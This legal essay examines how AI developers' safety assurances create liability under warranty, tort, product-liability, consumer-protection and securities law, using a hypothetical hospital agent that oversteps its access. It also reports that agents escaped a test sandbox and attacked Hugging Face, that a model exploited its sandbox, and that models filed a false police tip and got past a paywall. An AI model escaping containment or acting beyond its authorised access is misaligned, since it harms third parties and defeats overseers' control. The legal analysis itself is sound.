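Section 2-316 of the Code, *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (New York State Senate), covers the conflict between "will not" on a website and "as is" in the contract. Phrases like "as is" remove *implied* warranties, which arise without the seller saying anything, such as merchantability (roughly, that goods are fit for their ordinary use). Express warranties are harder to remove. A court reads the warranty and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can; otherwise, the disclaimer has no effect. The drafters thought a buyer was unlikely to mean to pay a real price for a "pseudo-obligation."

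A "will not" promise in the contract should therefore survive an "as is" clause on the next page. A promise that appears only on the website is harder to enforce. Under the parol evidence rule, when the parties have put their final agreement in writing, neither can use earlier statements to contradict it, and if they meant the document to be complete, they can't use such statements to add to it either. Many contracts contain a clause saying that the document is the entire agreement, and often another saying that salespeople have no authority to promise anything more. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* on disclaimers describes both the rule and these "lack of authority" clauses as protection for sellers against invented or unauthorized promises. They also protect sellers who made the promise and regret it. The hospital should copy the promise into the contract. If the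 company refuses, it may not be willing to be bound by it.

A trial period can also reduce the hospital's legal protection. A buyer who examines goods as fully as it wants before signing gets no implied warranty against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. The drafters expected professional buyers to notice more than laypeople, but did not expect a simple examination to reveal latent defects. A month's trial would be very unlikely to expose behavior that occurs once per thousand hospital-years.

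AI developers' standard terms use most of these tools. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users disclaimed even express warranties, as far as the law allowed, and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Business customers have had better terms, including a warranty that the services will conform "in all material respects" to OpenAI's documentation, and an indemnity (a promise to cover losses from other people's claims) for intellectual property disputes. That indemnity would not help a hospital whose agent had read patient records. The warranty might, but only if the documentation was specific about what the agent can access.

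Even a company that has clearly breached a warranty may not owe much. Section 2-719 (New York State Senate, *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*) lets the parties limit the buyer to repair, replacement or a refund. The buyer can still seek other remedies unless the contract expressly makes these exclusive, a presumption the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes also notes in its commentary. Contracts can also exclude consequential damages, the losses that follow from the defect, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Courts presume that it is when consumer goods cause bodily injury, but not when the loss is commercial.

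Most of the hospital's losses would be consequential, such as the costs of investigating the incident, notifying patients and dealing with regulators. Suppose the hospital pays $100,000 a year for the agent, the contract caps damages at one year's fees, and the incident costs $2 million. Even if the company has breached its warranty, the hospital can recover at most 5% of its loss.

The hospital can argue that an exclusive remedy has failed "of its essential purpose," which would make the Code's ordinary remedies available again. A remedy usually fails in this sense when the seller can't or won't make the promised repair. Fixing the agent would probably count as making that repair, even though the records have already been read. If the remedy fails, courts disagree about whether a separate exclusion of consequential damages survives, as FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers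 In Software License Agreements* explains.

### A promise to anyone who reads the advertisement

A company can also bind itself to people it has never bargained with. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised in London newspapers that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product three times a day for two weeks. It added that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought a smoke ball, used it as directed and caught influenza. The company refused to pay, arguing among other things that the advertisement was a mere puff and that she had never told it she was accepting an offer.

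In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, the English Court of Appeal ruled for Mrs Carlill. The company's deposit suggested that it meant the promise seriously, and its advertisement made an offer that readers could accept just by using the smoke ball. Because the company had promised money, the judges did not have to decide whether the ball prevented influenza, or whether the company had been careless in thinking so. This is close to Holmes's example of promising rain, because the company had taken on the risk of something it couldn't control.

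A statement on a product page that an agent "will not" do something differs from the smoke ball advertisement because it doesn't ask readers to do anything in return or say what they will get if it turns out to be wrong. "We will pay $1 million to any hospital whose patient records our agent opens without permission" would be a much better candidate for a binding offer. Developers rarely write sentences like this, perhaps because their lawyers know from *Carlill* that a court could enforce them.

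### False statements without a warranty

People outside the contract can sue in tort. In the United States, one basis is section 402B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose rules many state courts have adopted. Under this section, a seller who misrepresents a material fact about a product to the public is liable if a consumer suffers physical harm because someone justifiably relied on the statement. This applies even if the seller was neither dishonest nor careless and never dealt with the consumer. The court in *Hauter* also used this rule, which suited the facts because the boy's mother, rather than the boy, had bought the Gizmo.

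Section 402B requires "physical harm," which is a difficulty for the hospital because an agent that only reads patient records injures nobody physically. If the agent instead overwrites a penicillin allergy entry and a nurse, trusting the record, gives the patient penicillin, the patient may be physically harmed. The patient never saw the product page, but the Restatement's comments allow the reliance to be the buyer's, so the hospital's reliance may be enough. The patient would still have to persuade a court that a hospital patient is a "consumer" of billing software and that the agent is a "chattel," the section's term for the movable objects it covers.

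Negligent misrepresentation covers financial losses, but the claimant has to show carelessness. The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided by the House of Lords in 1963. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favorable reference. The client collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges said that someone with special knowledge or skill who takes responsibility for a statement, knowing that another person will reasonably rely on it, owes that person a duty of care. But the agency lost the case because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility." The ruling fits Moran's idea that a speaker gives someone a reason to believe by assuming responsibility, and can also decline to assume it.

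If the hospital's supplier had estimated the incident rate carelessly, this claim would fit better than a warranty claim. A claimant might also use a developer's published safety framework as evidence of what reasonable care requires. However, many American states bar negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties to a contract, which would leave the hospital with its warranty claim, subject to the cap. English law is more favorable to buyers. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, once a buyer shows that a false statement of fact led it into a contract, the other party has to prove that it had reasonable grounds for believing the statement, which would be hard for a company that had never tested its agent.

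Negligent misrepresentation can also cover statements written by a machine. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal member described as "remarkable" Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

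The ruling binds no other court, but its reasoning would apply readily to an agent that tells a hospital administrator, "I won't open any patient records." In a larger case, a Delaware judge ruled in July 2026 that Google must defend a defamation suit over false statements by its chatbot (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, whereas the hospital would sue because it relied on the statement, but in both cases the company may be liable for words that none of its employees wrote.

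Fraud is the hardest claim to prove. The House of Lords held in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that a speaker commits fraud only by making a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or without caring whether it is true. The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to run steam trams, but it still needed official consent, which it never fully received. The directors were not liable because they had honestly believed what they said. Even gross carelessness is not enough for fraud, although making a promise without intending to keep it can be fraud too. A claimant who proves fraud can often get around disclaimers and liability caps, since courts are reluctant to let a liar rely on them.

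Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American companies a further defense by shielding online services from many claims over content that others provide. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed a proposed class action accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe when it contained scam apps, though the plaintiffs could amend their complaint. The case suggests that courts may apply the shield even to a company's own claim of safety when other people caused the danger. A developer that describes its own agent seems to be in a weaker position, because it wrote the assurance and built the agent.

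### Whether AI software is a product

Several of these rules apply only to "goods," "chattels" or "products," and lawyers developed them for physical objects such as cranes and golf balls. According to FindLaw, the Uniform Commercial Code applies to most commercial software licenses. An agent that runs on the company's own servers looks more like a service, and the case law there is less settled. The drafters of section 2-313 left room for courts to apply its principles beyond sales, for example to rentals. Even if a court refuses to extend them to an agent, a promise in the contract still binds the company as an ordinary term.

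Product liability law matters for people who have no contract with the seller. In most states, the seller of a defective product is strictly liable for injuries the product causes, so the victim need not prove carelessness. Sanchez (2026), in *Are Apps Products?*, finds that trial courts have ruled inconsistently on whether apps count as products. A federal court handling social media addiction cases tried to simplify the question by asking it separately for each function of an app.

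The first prominent ruling on an AI chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and one had earlier refused to extend strict liability to the pictures and text of *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida ruling had treated the Lyft app as a product, in a suit by someone hit by a driver who was allegedly distracted by the app.

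The judge let Garcia's product claims proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and giving users no way to exclude indecent content. Garcia alleged that the app's design had made the harmful conversations possible. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

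This reasoning would make the hospital's case easier. When an agent finds a password and changes an allergy entry, the harm comes from its action on a computer system rather than from ideas it expressed. The missing access control is a design choice, like the missing age check.

No court went on to test the ruling in *Garcia*. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this and other suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

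Later cases have not settled the matter either. The order in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought suits against OpenAI together before one court in San Francisco. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve of them. The proceeding's title includes the word "product," but OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. In three suits over a mass shooting, the company also told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google argues more narrowly that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

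Some apparent victories for claimants concern other questions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a strict liability suit against OpenAI while a related state case went ahead, a decision about timing, as Daily Journal (2026) reported. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for negligently designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats whether product liability extends to such features as a question California courts have yet to decide. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let thousands of social media suits continue, but only because Meta and TikTok had appealed too early, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026).

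If courts decide that AI systems are services rather than products, express assurances will matter more. An injured person could still sue for negligence, but strict product liability would not apply, so a definite assurance in a contract may be the only basis for holding the company liable for a failure it took reasonable care to prevent.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines products to include software, and its preamble mentions AI systems and software used over the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules.

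A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how it could foreseeably be used, and whether it can keep learning after release. An assurance is part of that presentation, so it raises the standard even if the injured person never read it. A warning does not lower the standard as much, since according to the preamble, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The "will not" on the company's website therefore counts against it. The "as is" clause does not protect it, because companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive.

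The directive would also make it easier for a claimant to prove a defect. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, such as its test logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume a defect, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The company also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control. If it built the agent on another developer's model and the defect was in that model, the patient may be able to sue that developer as well.

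But only individuals can claim, and only for death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, or damage to property or data that the claimant doesn't use professionally. The patient who received penicillin therefore has a claim, but the hospital does not. A patient whose records the agent merely read probably has no claim under this directive either, though data protection law may help.

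Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. If a country misses the deadline, its residents can't sue a company under the directive, because directives don't by themselves impose duties on private parties. Residents must instead rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

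### Four wordings of the hospital sentence

The table compares four things the company might have told the hospital. The columns for section 402B and the EU directive assume that someone has suffered a bodily injury and that the agent counts as a product.

| What the company said | Express warranty | Section 402B | Negligent misrepresentation | Fraud | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent is safe." | Doubtful. A judge may call it opinion unless the context makes "safe" definite. | Doubtful for the same reason. | Weak, since the hospital must first show what the sentence claimed. | Possible if the company privately thought the agent dangerous. | Somewhat raises the safety people can expect. |
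| "We tested the agent and found it safe." | Covers the tests and their result. A later incident alone proves no breach. | Good if the company never ran the tests. | Strong if the company tested carelessly or misreported the result. | Strong if it ran no tests or hid a bad result. | Raises expectations. Having tested is no defense by itself. |
| "The agent will not act outside the systems you give it access to." | Strongest. One incident can prove a breach. | Strong, as with the Golfing Gizmo. | Good for the implied claim that something confines the agent now, weaker for the future. | Possible if the company knew that nothing confined the agent. | Raises expectations most. |
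| "We put the chance at 1 in 1,000 per hospital per year." | Weak. A judge may call it a prediction, and one incident doesn't disprove it. | Weak for the same reasons. | Strong if the company estimated carelessly. | Strong if its engineers' own figure was much higher. | Little effect. Disclosing a risk doesn't make a defective agent safe. |

"Tested and found safe" is the wording most likely to mislead a hospital. It sounds stronger than "safe," and it is easier to prove false if the company made up the tests. But it is still true if the company honestly ran a few inadequate tests, so a hospital that wants a stronger assurance should ask the company to describe the tests in the contract.

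If the company's engineers had put the risk at 1 in 1,000 in an internal memo, the hospital's lawyers would certainly show it to the court to challenge the words "will not." The memo might not prove fraud, because someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening at a given hospital can honestly say it won't happen there. That defense would be hard to believe if the memo said 1 in 5. The memo is irrelevant to the warranty claim, since the hospital doesn't have to show what anyone at the company believed.

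With the numerical wording, even a hospital that has suffered an incident struggles to show that the number was wrong. Suppose a judge initially sees a 95% chance that the true rate was 1 in 1,000, as the company said, and a 5% chance that it was 1 in 100. One incident in the first year is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it raises the 5% to about 34%. That is still not enough, because civil claimants usually have to show that their version is more likely than not. The hospital would need the incident records of the company's other customers, which it could demand during a lawsuit or could have asked for in the contract.

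## Regulators' and investors' claims over misleading safety statements

A regulator can act without waiting for those incident records. Under American deception law, it can ask what evidence the company had for its statement when it published it, and the company can lose even if its agent has not strayed in any deployment. Investors have a related claim against a company that uses misleading safety statements to sell them shares. A liability cap in the hospital's contract limits neither claim.

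### The impression an advertisement leaves

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency in the United States, enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under a policy it issued in 1983, the FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Businesses can be consumers too, so the ban covers what the company tells hospitals.

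The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so an advertisement can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is literally true, and a correction in small print doesn't necessarily help. In the late 1960s, Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and promised one to every customer, whatever they paid. Most people know that any tire can fail, but about 15% of tire buyers in a survey took the advertisement to mean that every Firestone tire was absolutely safe or free of defects. A federal appeals court thought that was enough to uphold the FTC's finding of deception. A judge in a warranty case might therefore dismiss "The agent is safe" as opinion, while the FTC could still take action against the hospital company for saying it.

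A product's name can mislead in the same way. Tesla sold driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability," although its website told drivers they had to keep watching the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case anyway. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's decision that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses for 30 days, but the department first gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name to sell cars in California. The hospital company would run a similar risk if it called its agent "SafeKeeper" and explained in a footnote that a person has to monitor it.

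### Evidence before the claim

In a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment made by Pfizer, the FTC reasoned that people who read an objective claim about a product assume the seller has a reasonable basis for it. A seller without one has therefore misled them, even if the claim turns out to be true. The seller must have its evidence before it makes the claim, so tests run after the FTC inquires are too late.

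This rule enforces the duty to have grounds, even when nobody has promised an outcome. Suppose the company says only that its agent "stays within the systems you connect," and so far this has been true at every hospital. The FTC can still bring a case if the company never tested the agent. The rule is stricter than Brandom's account of assertion, which lets a speaker wait for a challenge before giving reasons. A hospital can't enforce the rule because only the FTC can sue under the federal statute, although many states let consumers sue under similar laws.

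How much evidence a company needs depends partly on what it said. A company that says "tests show" needs the tests it describes. If a claim doesn't refer to specific evidence, the FTC considers the kind of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and what experts in the field would consider enough. A hospital AI agent that does something it shouldn't can cause serious harm, and testing it before sale is affordable, so the FTC would presumably expect a lot of evidence.

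The tests also have to match the claim. Firestone advertised that another of its tires stopped "25% quicker," but the FTC held that tests in only a narrow range of conditions couldn't support so general a statement. A developer that tests an agent only in its own sandbox and then describes how the agent behaves in hospitals has the same problem.

A company can't avoid the rule by giving a probability, because a figure like 1 in 1,000 implies a sound method for arriving at it. Suppose the company based that figure on a year's trial at 50 hospitals with no incidents. If the true rate were 1 in 100, such a trial would still have about a 60% chance of producing no incidents (0.99^50). The trial alone is therefore a poor basis for claiming 1 in 1,000, since its result is nearly as consistent with a rate ten times higher.

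The FTC has already acted against Evolv Technologies, which sold schools scanners advertised as using AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In a November 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons and stopped students over ordinary items such as laptops. In one case, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student with it. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to make unsupported claims about what its scanners could detect, and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. A similar right to cancel would help a hospital midway through a three-year contract, but it wouldn't compensate for an incident that had already happened.

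### Which statements the states are suing over

Most states have their own versions of the federal ban, which their attorneys general enforce. On 1 June 2026, Florida used its version to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A news release from the Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), accuses the company of "falsely assuring users" that ChatGPT "was safe."

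The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on a legal test close to the FTC's, and the statements it challenges vary greatly in how specific they are. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is among the vaguest. OpenAI could reasonably call this puffery, since it describes the company's purpose and no test could show it to be false. Florida will probably answer that the statement contributes to the net impression.

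OpenAI's advertising to parents is more definite. The company posted on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default," and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that it also told parents that "always-on teen safety protections" were built in. Although "helps" is a hedge, people can check whether the protections are always on. Florida alleges that children can enter a false date of birth or use ChatGPT without an account. If so, OpenAI often can't know that a user is a teenager, and it is hard to see how the protections could always be on for teenagers unless they apply to everybody.

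Florida also says that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. According to PPC Land's summary of the evidence, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement and cut months of planned safety evaluation to about a week. This allegation resembles a substantiation case because it concerns what OpenAI did before it made the claim. Whether testing is "adequate" is a matter of judgment, but OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that a week was enough if it had planned for months.

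Other allegations concern reliability. Florida objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm or manage someone's health without mentioning that it makes mistakes, and to Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." It also counts ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language as a false representation that it has human characteristics. That theory seems weak for adults, most of whom know they are using a computer program, but it may be more persuasive for children.

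To win its deception claim, Florida doesn't have to prove that particular people relied on these statements, though its separate fraud claim alleges that they did. The fraud claim also alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Under the English rule in *Derry v Peek*, "should have known" would not be enough for fraud, but it is enough for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation under Florida's deception statute. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted five misleading advertisements as five violations, the maximum would be $50,000, but if it counted each of a million users as a violation, the maximum would be $10 billion.

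Florida wants damages and a permanent order against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. On 28 September it also asked for a temporary injunction, which a court can grant before trial. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. These measures go well beyond correcting an advertisement. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that the attorney general justified the request by saying OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

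Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they too allege OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. According to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), Nebraska claims the company led the public to believe ChatGPT was a safe tool, and relies on two consumer-protection statutes and a law on designing online services for children. Iowa's case is more about missing warnings and restrictions, especially for minors.

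The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the suits seek fines of up to $50,000 per violation, the deletion of user data, and limits on testing advanced models.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that the company also said the teen version has safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, that outside experts review the model's behavior, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. OpenAI also wants rules that apply to the whole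 industry, not just one company.

OpenAI's answer is more careful than its advertising. "Designed to reduce exposure" describes OpenAI's intent and would be true even if the safeguards often failed, whereas a parent who reads "keep teens safe" expects the safeguards to work. If OpenAI had used the careful wording in its advertisements, the states would have a weaker deception case. The 15-minute average doesn't address the states' concern either, because they are worried about teenagers who use ChatGPT far more than that or at their worst moments.

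OpenAI introduced its teen version in August 2026, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. That could reduce the need for new safeguards, but it wouldn't excuse earlier advertisements. In October the watchdog Common Sense Media said some of the new protections don't work as intended, according to Fortune.

### Assurances about the company's own conduct

California's case is about a different kind of assurance. The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). As background, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company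 that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days.

The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to hold the models. By its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October, OpenAI had said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

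This seems a stronger basis for a deception claim than most of the statements about ChatGPT. A developer can't be sure how a new model will behave, but it knows whether anyone is watching its tests. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, an attack that went unnoticed for days is good evidence that it didn't provide it. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, since "we monitor our models" allows for gaps that "constantly" does not. It could also be harder to show that these statements affected what customers bought, because someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models, though customers who give its agents access to their own systems probably would.

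The state suits are at an early stage, and the attorneys general still have to prove their allegations. California's AI law, SB 53, separately prohibits large developers from making certain false statements about catastrophic risk.

### Suits that rely on the companies' warnings

The nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI took nearly the opposite approach when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026. Their aim is in the title of Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

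In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups write that the companies "have been frank" about the dangers of AI and, unfortunately, "are not wrong." They don't accuse the companies of hiding those dangers. They cite Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." The groups argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems and are building them anyway.

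California's unfair competition law allows this approach because it covers unlawful and unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the groups don't have to show that anyone was deceived. They may have trouble showing that they are entitled to sue, since the law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves.

Some states also use the companies' warnings. Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing ChatGPT's dangers, but in its design-defect claim it notes that OpenAI and Altman have themselves spoken of human extinction. When Iowa's attorney general announced her suit, she quoted Altman's recent comment that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

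A lawyer for an AI developer might conclude from this that the company should say less, because a warning that is a partial defense against a claim of deception can also be evidence for a claim of negligence. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox. A customer who read this can hardly complain that Anthropic hid the problem. But if a later model broke into someone else's computers in a similar way, the victim could use the report to show that Anthropic knew of the danger.

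In a similar situation, American courts generally don't let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner had been negligent, partly because owners might otherwise leave hazards unrepaired. Warnings have no equally general protection, and it would be hard to justify one, because a company shouldn't be able to excuse a dangerous activity simply by announcing that it is dangerous. Hugging Face, for example, didn't agree to take part in OpenAI's tests, and no warning to OpenAI's customers could have protected it.

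Saying less would also give a developer only limited protection. Claimants can demand its internal test results during a lawsuit, and a danger it knew about and concealed will look worse than one it published. I expect chief executives to keep talking about the end of the world, because they have done so for more than a decade and it makes their products sound powerful. Developers are more likely to stop publishing detailed test failures, which they often disclose voluntarily and which the public has no other way to learn about. Courts could reduce this risk by considering what a company did after it found the problem. If Anthropic repaired the weakness in its sandbox and tested the repair, its report would show both that it knew about the weakness and that it took care to fix it.

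### Opinions about safety in a share offering

Safety statements can mislead investors as well as customers. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing said in a press release that the aircraft was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that Boeing already knew one of the plane's flight-control systems posed a safety problem and was redesigning it. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

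The rules are strictest when a company offers its shares to the public. It must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes its business and main risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if this document contains a false statement of material fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. The company is liable even if it was honest and careful, much as a seller is for breaching an express warranty.

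Companies therefore often write "we believe". The US Supreme Court considered how far this wording protects them in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued the company. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that an opinion can still lead to liability in three ways.

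Suppose the hospital company goes public and writes in its registration statement, "We believe our agent is safe for hospitals because outside testers have checked its access controls."

1. The company may not hold the opinion. If its managers privately think the agent is dangerous, "we believe" is false.
2. The sentence may contain a false fact. If no outside tester checked the access controls, the company is liable for that part even if it sincerely thinks the agent is safe.
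3. The company may leave out facts about how it formed its opinion, when those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The testers may have had only two days, or seen only an older version of the agent, or advised against selling it to hospitals. The Court's own example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

The third way resembles the FTC's substantiation rule, since in both cases the reader assumes that the speaker has done some work before speaking. It also confirms that "we believe" removes less responsibility than it appears to. But the Court didn't require companies to mention every doubt. Investors know that opinions involve weighing conflicting facts, and a company needn't disclose that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues. The same is probably true if one tester among many had reservations.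 I think an investor would want to know, though, if that tester was the only person who had tested the agent on hospital software.

### Why a forecast has less protection in an initial public offering

A 1995 law gives companies that are already public an additional defense for statements about the future. Investors generally can't win a private suit over such a statement if the company labeled it as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without those warnings, investors must prove that the company actually knew the statement was false. This safe harbor could cover "We expect incidents to remain below 1 in 1,000" but not "Our access controls work," which is about the present.

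The safe harbor expressly excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. It also protects only companies that were already filing regular public reports when they made the statement. Congress meant it for companies with a track record. Investors in a newly public company have no earlier forecasts to compare with results and no history of market prices, so they depend more on what the company tells them.

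A company going public can still rely on *Omnicare*, because a forecast is a kind of opinion. It can also argue that specific warnings kept its forecast from misleading anyone, a defense that judges developed before Congress acted. But it can't insist that investors prove it knew the forecast was false. If the hospital company used the 50-hospital trial to claim "1 in 1,000" in its registration statement and didn't mention how small the trial was, investors would have a good argument under the third part of *Omnicare*.

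### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed the second amendment to its registration statement on 10 November 2026, two days before the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits sued. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident."

The passage in the registration statement is compatible with Anthropic's October 2025 risk report, although the two sound very different. In the report, the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misaligned actions as very low. The passage concerns how large the harm could be, while the report concerns how likely one kind of catastrophe is. An investor needs both to calculate an expected loss, but the documents describe them only in words, without numbers.

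Amodei's 25% is harder to compare with "very low" because it covers the future of AI in general, including other companies' systems and models nobody has built yet, whereas the risk report was about Anthropic's models at the time. A person can consistently believe that today's models are safe enough and that the technology may end badly. But a reader who saw only one of the two estimates would get a poor idea of either what the company's chief executive expects from AI or what Anthropic thought of the models it was selling.

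The documents' different purposes also explain some of the difference in tone. A company describes risks in a registration statement partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so its lawyers have good reason to include anything that might go wrong and little reason to add that it probably won't. Marketing has the opposite bias. Investors know that the lawyers write this way and tend to skim the warnings, so they may miss one that is meant seriously.

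Warnings can mislead too. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as something that *could* happen when, they alleged, it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. An AI developer runs the same risk if it tells investors only that its models "may" act without authorization when it knows they already have and the incidents matter to its business. The nonprofits cite reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that its model Claude got past a paywall to see Georgia's vote-count data.

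Investors can also sue over what a company says outside its registration statement, such as on its website or in a system card, but then they usually have to prove that it misled them deliberately or recklessly. The same sentence about safety is therefore riskier for Anthropic in its S-1 than in a product announcement. If a developer makes a strong safety claim to customers but leaves it out of its registration statement, this may be because investors wouldn't find it important or because the company's lawyers weren't willing to stand behind it.

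## Published safety frameworks and the laws that bind developers to them

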